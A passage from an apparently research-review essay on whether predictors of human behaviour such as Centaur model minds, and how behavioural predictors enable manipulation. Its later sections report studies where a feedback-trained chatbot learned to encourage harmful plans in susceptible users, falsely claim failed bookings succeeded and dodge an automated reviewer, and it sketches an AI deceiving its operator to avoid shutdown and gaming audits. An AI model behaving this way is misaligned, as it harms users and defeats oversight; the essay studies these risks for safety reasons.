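Suppose a participant expects 0.5 points from each machine, chooses the first and wins 1 point. With a learning rate α of 0.5, the first machine's expected value, V₁, rises to 0.75. The probability of choosing it again is 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V₁ − V₂))), which is 65 percent if β is 2.5. If the participant does choose it again and wins nothing, V₁ drops to 0.375 and the probability to 42 percent. This is a tiny model of the participant's mind, because V represents what the participant expects.

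Centaur has no part that its designers labeled as an expectation, but it predicted the choices of participants it had not trained on better than the specialist cognitive models in all but one experiment. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for the original Llama. Centaur thus typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models and 56 percent for Llama. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the cognitive models, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately.

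Centaur also predicted choices well when the experiment changed. In one task from its training data, participants choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then choose an alien there who may give them treasure. When a new study replaced the spaceships with magic carpets, Centaur's log loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a cognitive model of the task. Centaur also predicted people better than Llama did in a task with three slot machines, although its training data included only tasks with two machines or with more than three. It also outperformed Llama on a test of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

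To look for similarities to the brain, Binz and colleagues then tried to predict activity in each brain region of 94 people doing the two-step task from the models' internal numbers. Centaur's numbers predicted this activity better than Llama's, although neither model had trained on brain data. In scans of five other people reading sentences, Centaur's correlation with brain activity was only 0.007 higher than Llama's, a difference barely distinguishable from zero.

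### What Centaur's accuracy depends on

A model can predict people's choices well by picking up habits that have little to do with the task, such as a tendency to press the same key twice. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models to such patterns. They found that Centaur could beat those models without any description of the task. On other tasks, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the record of past choices.

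In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had fit people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", or kept only the sequence of choices.

| Text that Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive model |
|---|---|
| **Original** | 4 of 4 |
| **No instructions** | 4 of 4 |
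| **Order to always answer "J"** | 4 of 4 |
| **Only the sequence of choices** | 2 of 4 |

Centaur did best with the original text on every task, so it made some use of what Liu and Ding removed from it. They still conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

The result with only choices supports them, at least for two tasks. The other two alterations are weaker evidence. Without instructions, the transcript still describes what the participant saw and how many points each choice earned, so a reader could work out much of the task. The participants were never given the order to answer "J", and their recorded choices did not follow it, so obeying it would have made Centaur a worse predictor, regardless of what it understood.

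Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the shortcut idea on a larger scale. They trained smaller models on Psych-101, altered the text of 27 experiments, and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. The models kept 84 percent of their advantage when the instructions were removed. When the format stayed the same but placeholders such as "some points" replaced what participants saw and won, the models did worse than random guessing, and they did worse still when given only the choices. Hiding what participants saw and their feedback accounted for 76 percent of the total loss.

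This is good evidence that the models normally use the content of the task. But it doesn't show that past choices contain so little information, because a model trained on the choices alone might do considerably better. A model has to be confidently wrong to do worse than random guessing, which suggests that the unfamiliar text misled these models. Oh and Gobet tested models with at most 14 billion parameters rather than Centaur itself, though they used the same data and a similar training method.

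Researchers also tested whether shuffling the order of past trials changed the models' predictions. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out of three objects, and each trial was independent of the others. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions. In another, people chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in this experiment. A model that had learned only a general habit of repeating or alternating keys would be unlikely to show this difference.

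### A participant or a reader

A model that uses the right information may not use it as a person would. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can predict someone's next choice well and still behave nothing like them. Suppose a participant chooses one slot machine 53 times, then notices that the other has become better and chooses it 47 times. A rule that always repeats the participant's last choice is right in 98 of 99 predictions, but it would never switch machines if it made the choices itself.

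When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices in a task like this, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately but switched more appropriately. The researchers compared both models with simulated learners, but people are also known to switch in such tasks. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people did.

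In another slot-machine task, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, making its own choices, earned about as many points as people and explored unfamiliar options to a similar degree, but Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when more choices remained. These failures show that Centaur is not a faithful copy of a participant. It could still be a rough one, because a small error can lead to further errors over a long run of its own choices. In the prediction test, errors are less likely to build up because the model predicts each choice from the person's real earlier choices.

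*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) objects that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human thinking and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. O'Grady (2025), reporting on the critics for *Science*, mentions that Centaur recalled far too many digits and had superhuman reaction times. Bowers and colleagues add that even a model that passed such tests might not explain anything, because successful prediction does not imply explanation.

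*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection. Established theories of the mind rule out some behavior. For example, no serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn to predict such memories if they appeared in its training data. The paper concludes that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behavior without cognition. Because of the flexibility the paper describes, a good fit explains little about why people have the limits they have. But a system that could model all kinds of behavior may still contain a model of people, just as a computer that can run any program may be running a model of the weather.

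A second paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), compares Centaur to someone who is given the beginning of a story and has to finish it. The stories are about people in psychology experiments, but Centaur is not a participant in any of them. Its task is always to continue a text.

This describes Centaur's task accurately but doesn't explain how Centaur performs it. Readers often predict what a character will do next by keeping track of what the character wants and believes. So the comparison shows that Centaur doesn't have to be a mind like a participant's, but it may still contain a model of one.

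Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show that systems not presented as models of the mind can match Centaur. They gave general-purpose language models information about the two-step task and compared their predictions with 300 human decisions. The best of them, Llama 4 Maverick, had a log loss of 0.54, close to Centaur's 0.51. But the information included which choices would pay off on the current trial, which the participants could not know. When the researchers withheld it, the log loss rose to 0.67, close to the 0.69 expected from random guessing. The near match is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to equal Centaur.

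Their brain comparison has a similar weakness. The language models produced patterns of brain activity that correlated with real scans at up to 0.93, but the researchers had shown the models an example of such a pattern and acknowledge that they may largely have reproduced it. The result still suggests that a high correlation with brain activity can be easy to obtain.

Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur on four features that standard theories say people use in the two-step task. They gave it credit only for retaining information between steps. They gave it none for learning from feedback, because its parameters don't change during the task, or for planning, because it has no explicit representation of where each spaceship tends to fly. It also lacks the narrow limits of human memory. But a network can update its internal numbers as it reads, without changing its parameters, and those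 numbers could encode expected rewards or the spaceships' destinations. Da Pelo and colleagues did not examine Centaur's internal numbers for this information.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with the Centaur paper, reports that Centaur predicted people better than its base model did on new tasks in a larger dataset, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This counts against the idea that Centaur had merely memorized quirks of its training data. But it doesn't answer the objection that accurate prediction doesn't establish the mechanism.

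The 2026 study also found that adding a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results changed language models' fit by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The models were predicting choices in laboratory tasks, and much of what sets a participant apart may already be visible in their earlier choices.

### Networks small enough to read

Centaur's size makes it hard to say what it has learned. Some predictors are so small that researchers can work out their whole strategy. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar trained networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. A recurrent network carries numbers, called units, from one trial to the next and updates them after each choice and reward. Networks with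 only one to four units often predicted choices better than classical cognitive models and as well as much larger networks.

With two options, a network's single unit can represent how strongly the participant currently prefers one over the other. Each trial has four possible combinations of choice and reward, since the participant chooses either option and is either rewarded or not. For each combination, researchers can plot the change in preference against the preference before the trial. The four curves describe everything the network does. In the standard learning model they would have a simple, fixed form, but in the trained networks they sometimes didn't. For example, the tendency to repeat a choice could depend on how strong the preference already was.

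In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues used neural networks to find out which part of a cognitive model was wrong. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time, which produced 617,871 usable trials. For people outside the training data, the best handmade learning model predicted 60.6 percent of choices and a recurrent network predicted 68.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing.

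The researchers then kept the structure of the handmade model but let neural networks learn its equations. Accuracy hardly changed, at 60.8 percent. The limitation was therefore the information the model stored, essentially one expected value for each option and the last choice, rather than the form of its equations. To predict better, models needed separate and more flexible memories of past events. This illustrates the argument about states, because the predictor improved when it kept distinctions that the participants' own choices depended on. The researchers also learned something about human memory from the improvement.

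Binz and colleagues similarly used Centaur to improve a simpler model of choice. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of different reliability. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, produced the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fit the choices much worse than Centaur did. In the cases that only Centaur predicted correctly, people preferred a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the number of positive ratings and the most reliable expert's rating, and the new model fit as well as Centaur.

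In that experiment, a strategy that fits in one sentence predicted choices as well as a network with 70 billion parameters. Its success, like that of the tiny networks, doesn't prove that people follow these strategies in their heads, since another process could lead to the same choices. But a readable strategy shows how little of the person an accurate predictor may need to model. Even such a small model can have practical power, as researchers have used networks trained on people's choices to steer those choices.

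### Looking for traits and beliefs

For larger predictors, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal numbers. If a probe can predict users' ages from their user states, those states contain information about age.

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel reduced the Facebook Likes of some 58,000 volunteers to about 100 numbers per person, using a method closely related to matrix factorization. This step used no information about anyone's traits. Simple regressions on the numbers could then distinguish a Democrat from a Republican 85 percent of the time, and a gay man from a heterosexual man 88 percent of the time.

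A recommender may contain information about its users that isn't necessary for its recommendations. In *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, Christian Ganhör and colleagues (2022) recovered users' gender from the user states of a film and music recommender, then trained the recommender to make this difficult. Afterwards, the user states revealed much less about gender, and the recommendations were only slightly worse. The user states had contained gender mainly because it is correlated with taste.

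A probe can also mislead if it is powerful enough to learn the property by itself, so researchers keep probes simple and check them against arbitrary labels. To find out whether the model uses the information, they can change its internal numbers and see whether its output changes. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Yida Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on a chatbot based on Llama 2. Probes could read the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class from its internal numbers during a conversation. Changing those numbers changed the chatbot's answers, so the model was using the estimates.

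Traits like these are still not beliefs or steps of reasoning. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, by Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang (2024), comes closer by studying beliefs. The study gave language models short stories in which a character might or might not notice a change. Probes could read from the models' internal numbers whether the character's belief was true or false, separately from what was true in the story. Altering those numbers also changed how well the models answered questions about the character's thinking.

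A language model that only continues texts can have parts that stand for a character's beliefs, which makes it a mental model of a person in a limited sense. Centaur began as such a language model, and probes could help show whether it uses anything similar to predict choices between slot machines. A click predictor is less likely to represent beliefs this way, because its training data don't include descriptions of what people think, and much of its accuracy can come from users' stable tastes.

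### Whether a utility function describes a mind

People can disagree about whether a model represents anything mental even when they can see every part of it. Economists have argued for decades about whether utility functions do. A utility function assigns a number to each option, and the model predicts that people will choose, or are more likely to choose, the option with the highest number. If someone's choices are consistent enough, economists can always construct such a function from the choices alone.

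Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008) that a utility function only summarizes a person's choices. In their view, saying that a person maximizes utility means that the person chooses consistently, not that the brain calculates anything. They conclude that brain scans can't refute an economic model, because the model contains no claims about the brain.

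In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend the opposite view. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories depend on them, although nobody sees an electron directly. Dietrich and List think economists should treat beliefs and preferences the same way. In their view, choices are evidence for a theory whose subject is mental states. They also reject the idea that economists should replace beliefs and preferences with brain processes.

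The tram model described earlier assumes that commuters weigh the fare plus c times the minutes they expect to spend. A commuter who expects a 20-minute ride and values each minute at $0.30 counts the time as $6, as does one who expects 30 minutes and values each minute at $0.20. As long as nothing changes, the two will choose identically, so no record of their choices can separate what they believe about the ride from how much they want to save time. If the tram company convinces both that the ride takes 20 minutes, the time still counts as $6 for the first commuter but drops to $4 for the second, who becomes more likely to take the tram.

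Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that this only adds more choices to summarize. But if a model correctly predicts how people respond to new information, using separate terms for what they expect and what they want, there is some reason to say it represents beliefs and desires. There is no such reason for a model fitted only to ridership under a fixed timetable, even if its equation contains a term called "expected minutes". Inspectors enforcing a ban on mental models of people would therefore need to know more than the terms' names.

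### Mind crime and unexpected agents

Arbital's concern about mindcrime was that the most accurate predictor of a person might have to compute something with the structure of human thinking. The evidence suggests that this depends on which behavior the model has to predict. A network with four units can predict choices between slot machines about as well as far larger networks, and it would be very surprising if four numbers that change once per trial were conscious. Oh and Gobet found that on familiar experiments a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. If a small model already captures nearly everything predictable in such choices, training does little to reward a larger one for simulating the participants in more detail.

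Larger models had an advantage on new experiments, and conversation and writing contain much more to predict than a series of key presses. Language models already represent some of what a character in a story believes. A number that stands for "thinks the milk is in the fridge" is not obviously a thought, still less an experience, but the accuracy of the predictions can't settle such questions. If Block was right, even perfect behavior doesn't prove that there is a mind behind it. By the same reasoning, designers who want to rule out mind crime have to examine the computation itself, because they can't rely on the kind of data they trained on or the kind of forecast they get.

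The risk of unexpected agents depends more on how far ahead people plan. In the two-step task, a participant who plans compares the spaceships by where each is likely to go. If a spaceship has a 70 percent chance of reaching a planet worth 0.6 and a 30 percent chance of reaching one worth 0.2, its value is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. A model can predict this participant's choices by computing the same weighted sum for each spaceship, without pursuing a goal.

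Predicting the result of two weeks of research would probably take a much deeper search, and a network might learn a general planning procedure to do it. That procedure could serve the wrong goal in situations unlike the training data, as Taylor feared. Kumar and Garrabrant judge that modeling humans only slightly raises the risk of unexpected agents. This seems reasonable for models of clicks and purchases but is probably too optimistic for models that must predict long and difficult plans.

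## Influencing people with a predictor of behavior alone

Predicting someone's long-term plans may require a model that contains something like a mind, but influencing someone often requires only a record of what has worked on other people. Manipulation is one of the main hazards behind the proposals for a human-model restriction, yet a ban on mental models of people would not stop manipulators who can rely on such records.

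### Keeping what works

Suppose a streaming service writes four versions of its cancellation page and shows each one to 10,000 customers who want to cancel. The plain version leads to 7,000 cancellations, the version that asks for a reason leads to 6,850, the one that offers a discount leads to 6,400, and the one with a small, gray confirmation link leads to 5,500. Two equally effective versions would rarely differ by more than about 130 cancellations, so the service can be confident that the gray link keeps the most customers. It adopts that version.

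The service's entire model of its customers is four counts. The counts don't show why the gray link works, because a customer who couldn't find it looks the same in the data as one who decided to stay. A company that always keeps the version with the fewest cancellations can therefore deceive its customers without anyone planning to.

The more versions of the page the service tries, the more customers it can expect to keep. If the effects of possible pages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of four pages will on average raise the share of customers who stay by about 2 points compared with a typical page, the best of 100 by about 5 points, and the best of 10,000 by nearly 8. But testing 10,000 pages on 10,000 customers each would take 100 million customers. With a behavioral predictor, the service can do most of this testing in simulation. The predictor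 has to be accurate for pages unlike those in its training data, but it doesn't have to represent anyone's reasons for staying or leaving.

### Steering choices with a small network

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to test whether quantitative models of choice can influence people more effectively than general psychological principles. Each participant chose 100 times between two options, each with 25 rewards. The competitors' algorithms set when each reward would be available, to try to make people favor one option.

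*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports 3,521 participants and describes an algorithm with a simple rule. Choosing the favored option produced rewards in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps between them. Choosing the other option at first produced no reward and interrupted the pattern. In *Towards Choice Engineering*, Loewenstein reports that the designs based on quantitative models were the most effective in the competition.

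Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to steer people's choices. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the choices people make in the ordinary version of a task. They then used this predictor as a simulated person to train a second network, the adversary, because training required far more attempts than human participants could provide. They trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rewarding it whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Finally, they used the adversary on new people in three tasks.

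| Task | People who supplied training data | People the adversary steered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose between two squares** | 484 | 157 | People chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for no preference |
| **Press a key for common shapes but not for a rare one** | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the shapes came in random order |
| **Invest money with a partner** | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

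The first task was the one from the competition, so the adversary also had to give each square 25 rewards. It mostly placed rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. For example, some people tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just as they left it.

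The adversary needed an accurate model of human behavior to do this. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a standard learning model, it got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the adversary trained on human data.

In the investment task, the participant received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could send some to the adversary. The researchers tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. It started with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. The adversary had learned only which repayments tend to be followed by larger investments, though a swindler might act the same way. When the researchers instead rewarded it for equal earnings, it used the same predictor to make the outcome fairer.

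The predictors were also far too small to simulate a participant in detail. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* gives their sizes as ten, eight and three units for the three tasks.

In the first and third tasks, the predictor used some information about individuals. It followed each participant's choices and passed the adversary a user state. In the key-pressing task, however, the adversary received no information about the participant's responses. It had learned from pooled data to show more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people make more mistakes on them. It therefore influenced people with an aggregate model, although the effect was modest, at two extra errors in 350 trials. The tasks differ too much to show how much the user state added in the other two. The stakes were low in all three, with participants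 earning a cent per reward or unit of money.

An AI may not need a theory of people even to exploit their trust. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), by Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, three people and an AI assistant answered trivia questions as a team, and the assistant secretly tried to make the team do badly. It used a model of how its teammates' trust changes over time. One version drew on the psychological literature, and the other came from data alone. The assistant was able to harm the team with either version.

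In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up, George, Iyer and colleagues examined how the first two of Dezfouli's tasks affect people's patterns of choice. They fitted networks with four hidden units to behavioral data and looked for fixed points, the preferences at which a network settles if the same event keeps happening. In the task with two options, the fixed point for choosing one of them without reward moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale, from a slight preference for one option to odds of about three to one for the other. The fixed points for rewarded choices hardly moved, according to the group's companion abstract, so the adversary mainly changed how people respond when a choice goes unrewarded.

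The follow-up also reports that 36 percent of people resisted the adversary and that a person's baseline predicts their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. This would help a manipulator decide whom to approach. But if susceptibility means the change from a person's baseline, some negative correlation is automatic. Even if people's final preferences were unrelated to their baselines, the slope relating change to baseline would be −1. The reported slope is −0.86.

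### Persuasion with and without personal data

Changing someone's political opinion seems to require knowing more about them than getting them to click on a square does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. In the average condition, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points more than no persuasive conversation did.

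Personalization added only 0.43 points. The researchers tried three methods of personalization. All three used the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and two also used nine facts about the participant's background and politics. None of the methods ever added more than 1 point.

Post-training, the additional training a language model receives after learning to predict text, often made a larger difference. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change the listener's opinion. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is the same method as in the cancellation page example, with a predictor in place of the 10,000 customers. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for open-weight models and made a model with 8 billion parameters about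 as persuasive as GPT-4o. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.50 points apart.

The advantage over personalization was much smaller for models that large companies had already post-trained. For those models, the reward model added an average of 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter much.

The 0.43 points also leave out one kind of personalization, which is responding to what the participant has just written. Every chatbot in the study could do this, whether or not it had received personal data beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. That gain may come partly from answering the person's own objections and partly from making more arguments. The study therefore shows that a personal profile adds little to a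 conversation, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would be just as persuasive if it ignored what the person said.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on the value of tailoring. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked Americans to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and six charities after reading a post for each charity. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had a chatbot argue against experts' advice on the budget for a fictional city's flood barrier.

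| Experiment | Personal data | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Hackenburg and colleagues** | Opinion, reasons for it and sometimes background | 0.43 points more persuasion |
| **Caffier and colleagues, first experiment (658 people)** | Age group, gender, politics and religiosity | No significant increase in donations |
| **Caffier and colleagues, second experiment (642 people)** | The same | Donations of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts |
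| **Yazan and colleagues (407 people)** | Work or studies, and hobbies | Less persuasion with a neutral tone |

An increase from 11.1 to 13.7 percent is a relative gain of nearly a quarter, which sounds much larger than 0.43 points. But the six charities were competing for the same ten cents, so a tailored post could gain partly at the expense of the others. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 posts. Only the human writers changed, from people trained in behavioral science to members of the public who wrote for people like themselves. The different results may come from those writers or from chance.

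"Personalized" also means different things in these studies. Caffier and colleagues sorted participants into 24 groups, so one post might address all older, religious, right-leaning men. An advertiser can do this with an aggregate model of each group. In the flood experiment, the chatbot used the same arguments for everyone and only explained them in terms of each person's work or hobbies. Yazan and colleagues found that either this personalization or a warm tone alone made a neutral chatbot less persuasive, but combining them had little net effect. Choosing arguments to suit each person might work better than adding a remark about their hobby.

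Some of the best-known evidence for personalization comes from different comparisons. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given demographic information about its opponent, was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two thirds of trials. That figure reflects both the benefit of the information and GPT-4's general skill at debating. In four studies by Matz and colleagues, messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles did better than untailored messages. This is a fairer test of tailoring, and personality may be a better basis for it than age or gender.

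The choice of control group can determine the result. Yazan and colleagues report that a team led by Lin concluded from three political experiments that personalization was the most effective strategy. The team then added a group that received no personalized answers in a fourth experiment and found no significant difference. A mismatched message is also a poor control. In the first donation experiment, people gave a larger share to tailored posts than to posts meant for someone quite unlike them, but much of that gap arose because the mismatched posts did badly.

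Overall, the evidence suggests that group-level or superficial tailoring usually adds little to a good general argument. We can infer less from it about what an AI could do with years of someone's private messages.

This persuasion can be rational or manipulative. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar, et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, whereas rational persuasion gives reasons and evidence that the person can evaluate. In nine experiments with 10,101 people, a model's use of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often it changed people's beliefs or behavior. A system that keeps whichever tactics work will therefore not always choose manipulation, but nothing in the procedure discourages manipulation when it works best.

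### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can increase engagement by finding items people like or by changing what they like. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the second with simulated users. Each user had a preference vector that shifted in response to the items offered, and an item's value to the user was the inner product of the item's vector and the user's. Users with certain preferences chose more consistently, which made it easier to keep them engaged.

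The researchers compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time. They then scored the items users chose separately by the users' current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
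|---|---|---|---|
| **Immediate engagement** | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| **Long-term engagement** | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| **Long-term engagement with a penalty for shifting preferences** | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement by moving users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy. Judged by their original preferences, the users' eventual choices had slightly negative value. The recommender for immediate engagement also shifted their preferences, though less strongly and without any incentive to plan for it.

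Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-term recommender without access to the simulated users, using a model learned from 7,500 short histories of what the users had seen and chosen, together with an assumed formula linking preferences to choices. The recommender shifted preferences in much the same way, scoring 6.40 by the users' current preferences and −1.24 by their original ones. Behavioral records were thus enough to learn how to change the users, although no record included a statement of what anyone wanted.

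The researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, and they don't claim that it always does in reality. They cite experiments in which changes to what people see affected their behavior, mood and beliefs, but as of 2022 nobody had measured how much real recommenders manipulate preferences. The result is best read as showing that an engagement objective can reward changing users' preferences. The penalized recommender also shows that designers can reduce the problem by changing the objective without changing the predictive model.

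### Learning whom to target

In each of these cases, a system learned from many people what would influence people, but training on pooled data can also teach a system to treat a few people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most rated sound advice highly, but some gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to do it.

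Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did this without being given a theory of vulnerability or a list of vulnerable people. The users' background descriptions contained hints, such as that a person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues found that the chatbot also learned to target people when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

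A small calculation shows why training leads to this. Suppose 70 percent of ordinary users and 30 percent of susceptible users approve of sound advice, while 20 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of susceptible users approve of encouragement. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the three possible policies get these approval rates:

- Sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 69.2 percent
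- Encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 21.4 percent
- Encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 0.70 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 70.4 percent

Targeting raises approval by only 1.2 points, but it still gets the most approval of any policy, so training will favor it if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. If it can't, giving everyone sound advice gets the most approval. Denying the chatbot information about individuals would have prevented the harm in this example, even if the chatbot had exact figures for how common each type of user was.

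The targeting was also hard to detect. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, because the tests contained nothing that triggered the harmful behavior. Mixing in safety training didn't help much, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. All the users were simulated, and real people may give different feedback, but the incentive to target users requires only that a few people sometimes reward harmful answers and that something in their messages distinguishes them from other users.

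### Passing an audit with a model of the average reviewer

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument that human models weaken audits applies even when a system models only the average reviewer and doesn't target anyone.

In the earlier example of the transit system, reviewers approved 18 of the 20 good designs and 8 of the 80 bad ones. For a design picked at random, approval raises the chance that it is good from 20 to 69 percent. Now suppose the system can predict the reviewers' verdicts and submits only designs that they will approve. Each submission then has a 69 percent chance of being good both before and after the review. The submissions are better than random designs, but the developers no longer learn anything new from the review.

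The situation is worse if the system has another reason to choose bad designs, such as that they take less computation to produce. It could submit one of the 8 bad designs that reviewers approve of and pass every time, without information about who the reviewers are or why they miss the flaws.

The political experiments provide some evidence that choosing replies for how well people receive them can reduce quality. When Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to choose replies from open-weight chatbots, the replies became more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same chatbots to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.89 points without making them significantly more persuasive.

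The falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but not when they were told to invent information. Conversations with many claims tended to contain more errors, so selection can produce worse outputs even when the flaws don't help. The loss of 2.22 points is small, though, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

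Another of Williams and colleagues' settings is closer to an audit. Users asked a chatbot to book a trip, and when the booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. None of the users could see the failure, so the chatbot didn't need to find gullible ones. When the researchers used a second language model as an automatic reviewer to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings. It learned instead to talk people out of traveling, a form of misconduct that the reviewer tended to miss.

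People who rate a chatbot's answers for a company are harder to exploit individually, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater. Williams and colleagues point out that it can then use only tricks that work on the average rater. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions. The average rater's weaknesses often matter most in an audit, because a second reviewer with the same weakness won't catch the first reviewer's error.

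### What knowledge of one person adds

If reviewers have different weaknesses, an average model is much less useful to a manipulator. Suppose a company has five reviewers and designs can have five kinds of flaw. Each reviewer always overlooks a different kind and always catches the other four. On average, each kind of flaw gets past 20 percent of reviewers, so the average gives a manipulator no basis for choosing among them. If the manipulator knows which reviewer will see the design and what that person overlooks, it can get a flawed design approved every time.

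All the useful information here is person-by-item signal, in the sense used for Maya's survey answers. Digital twins like those Ahn and colleagues tested would be poor at this, because they recovered little of that signal. A record of each reviewer's past decisions would be much better.

Person-specific knowledge also matters more when a manipulator gets few attempts. A fraudulent email that fools 3 percent of people is useful to someone who can send a million, but an AI trying to deceive its operator may have only one target. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, and the operator notices half of the failures and shuts the AI down. The chance that the AI succeeds before it is shut down is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18 percent. If knowledge of the operator raised the success rate per attempt to 60 percent, the overall chance would be 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75 percent.

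This is an important point in favor of limiting what an AI knows about the people who supervise it. Arbital's concern was specifically that an AI might manipulate its programmers. Limiting this knowledge gives only partial protection, because some tactics work on most people. For example, the adversary in the investment task could have gained a new participant's trust with large repayments before learning anything about that participant.

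Some harms need information about a particular person. A blackmailer has to know a secret that the victim wants to keep, and an impostor has to know whom the victim trusts. But a database can hold these facts, and using them doesn't always require a model of how the victim thinks.

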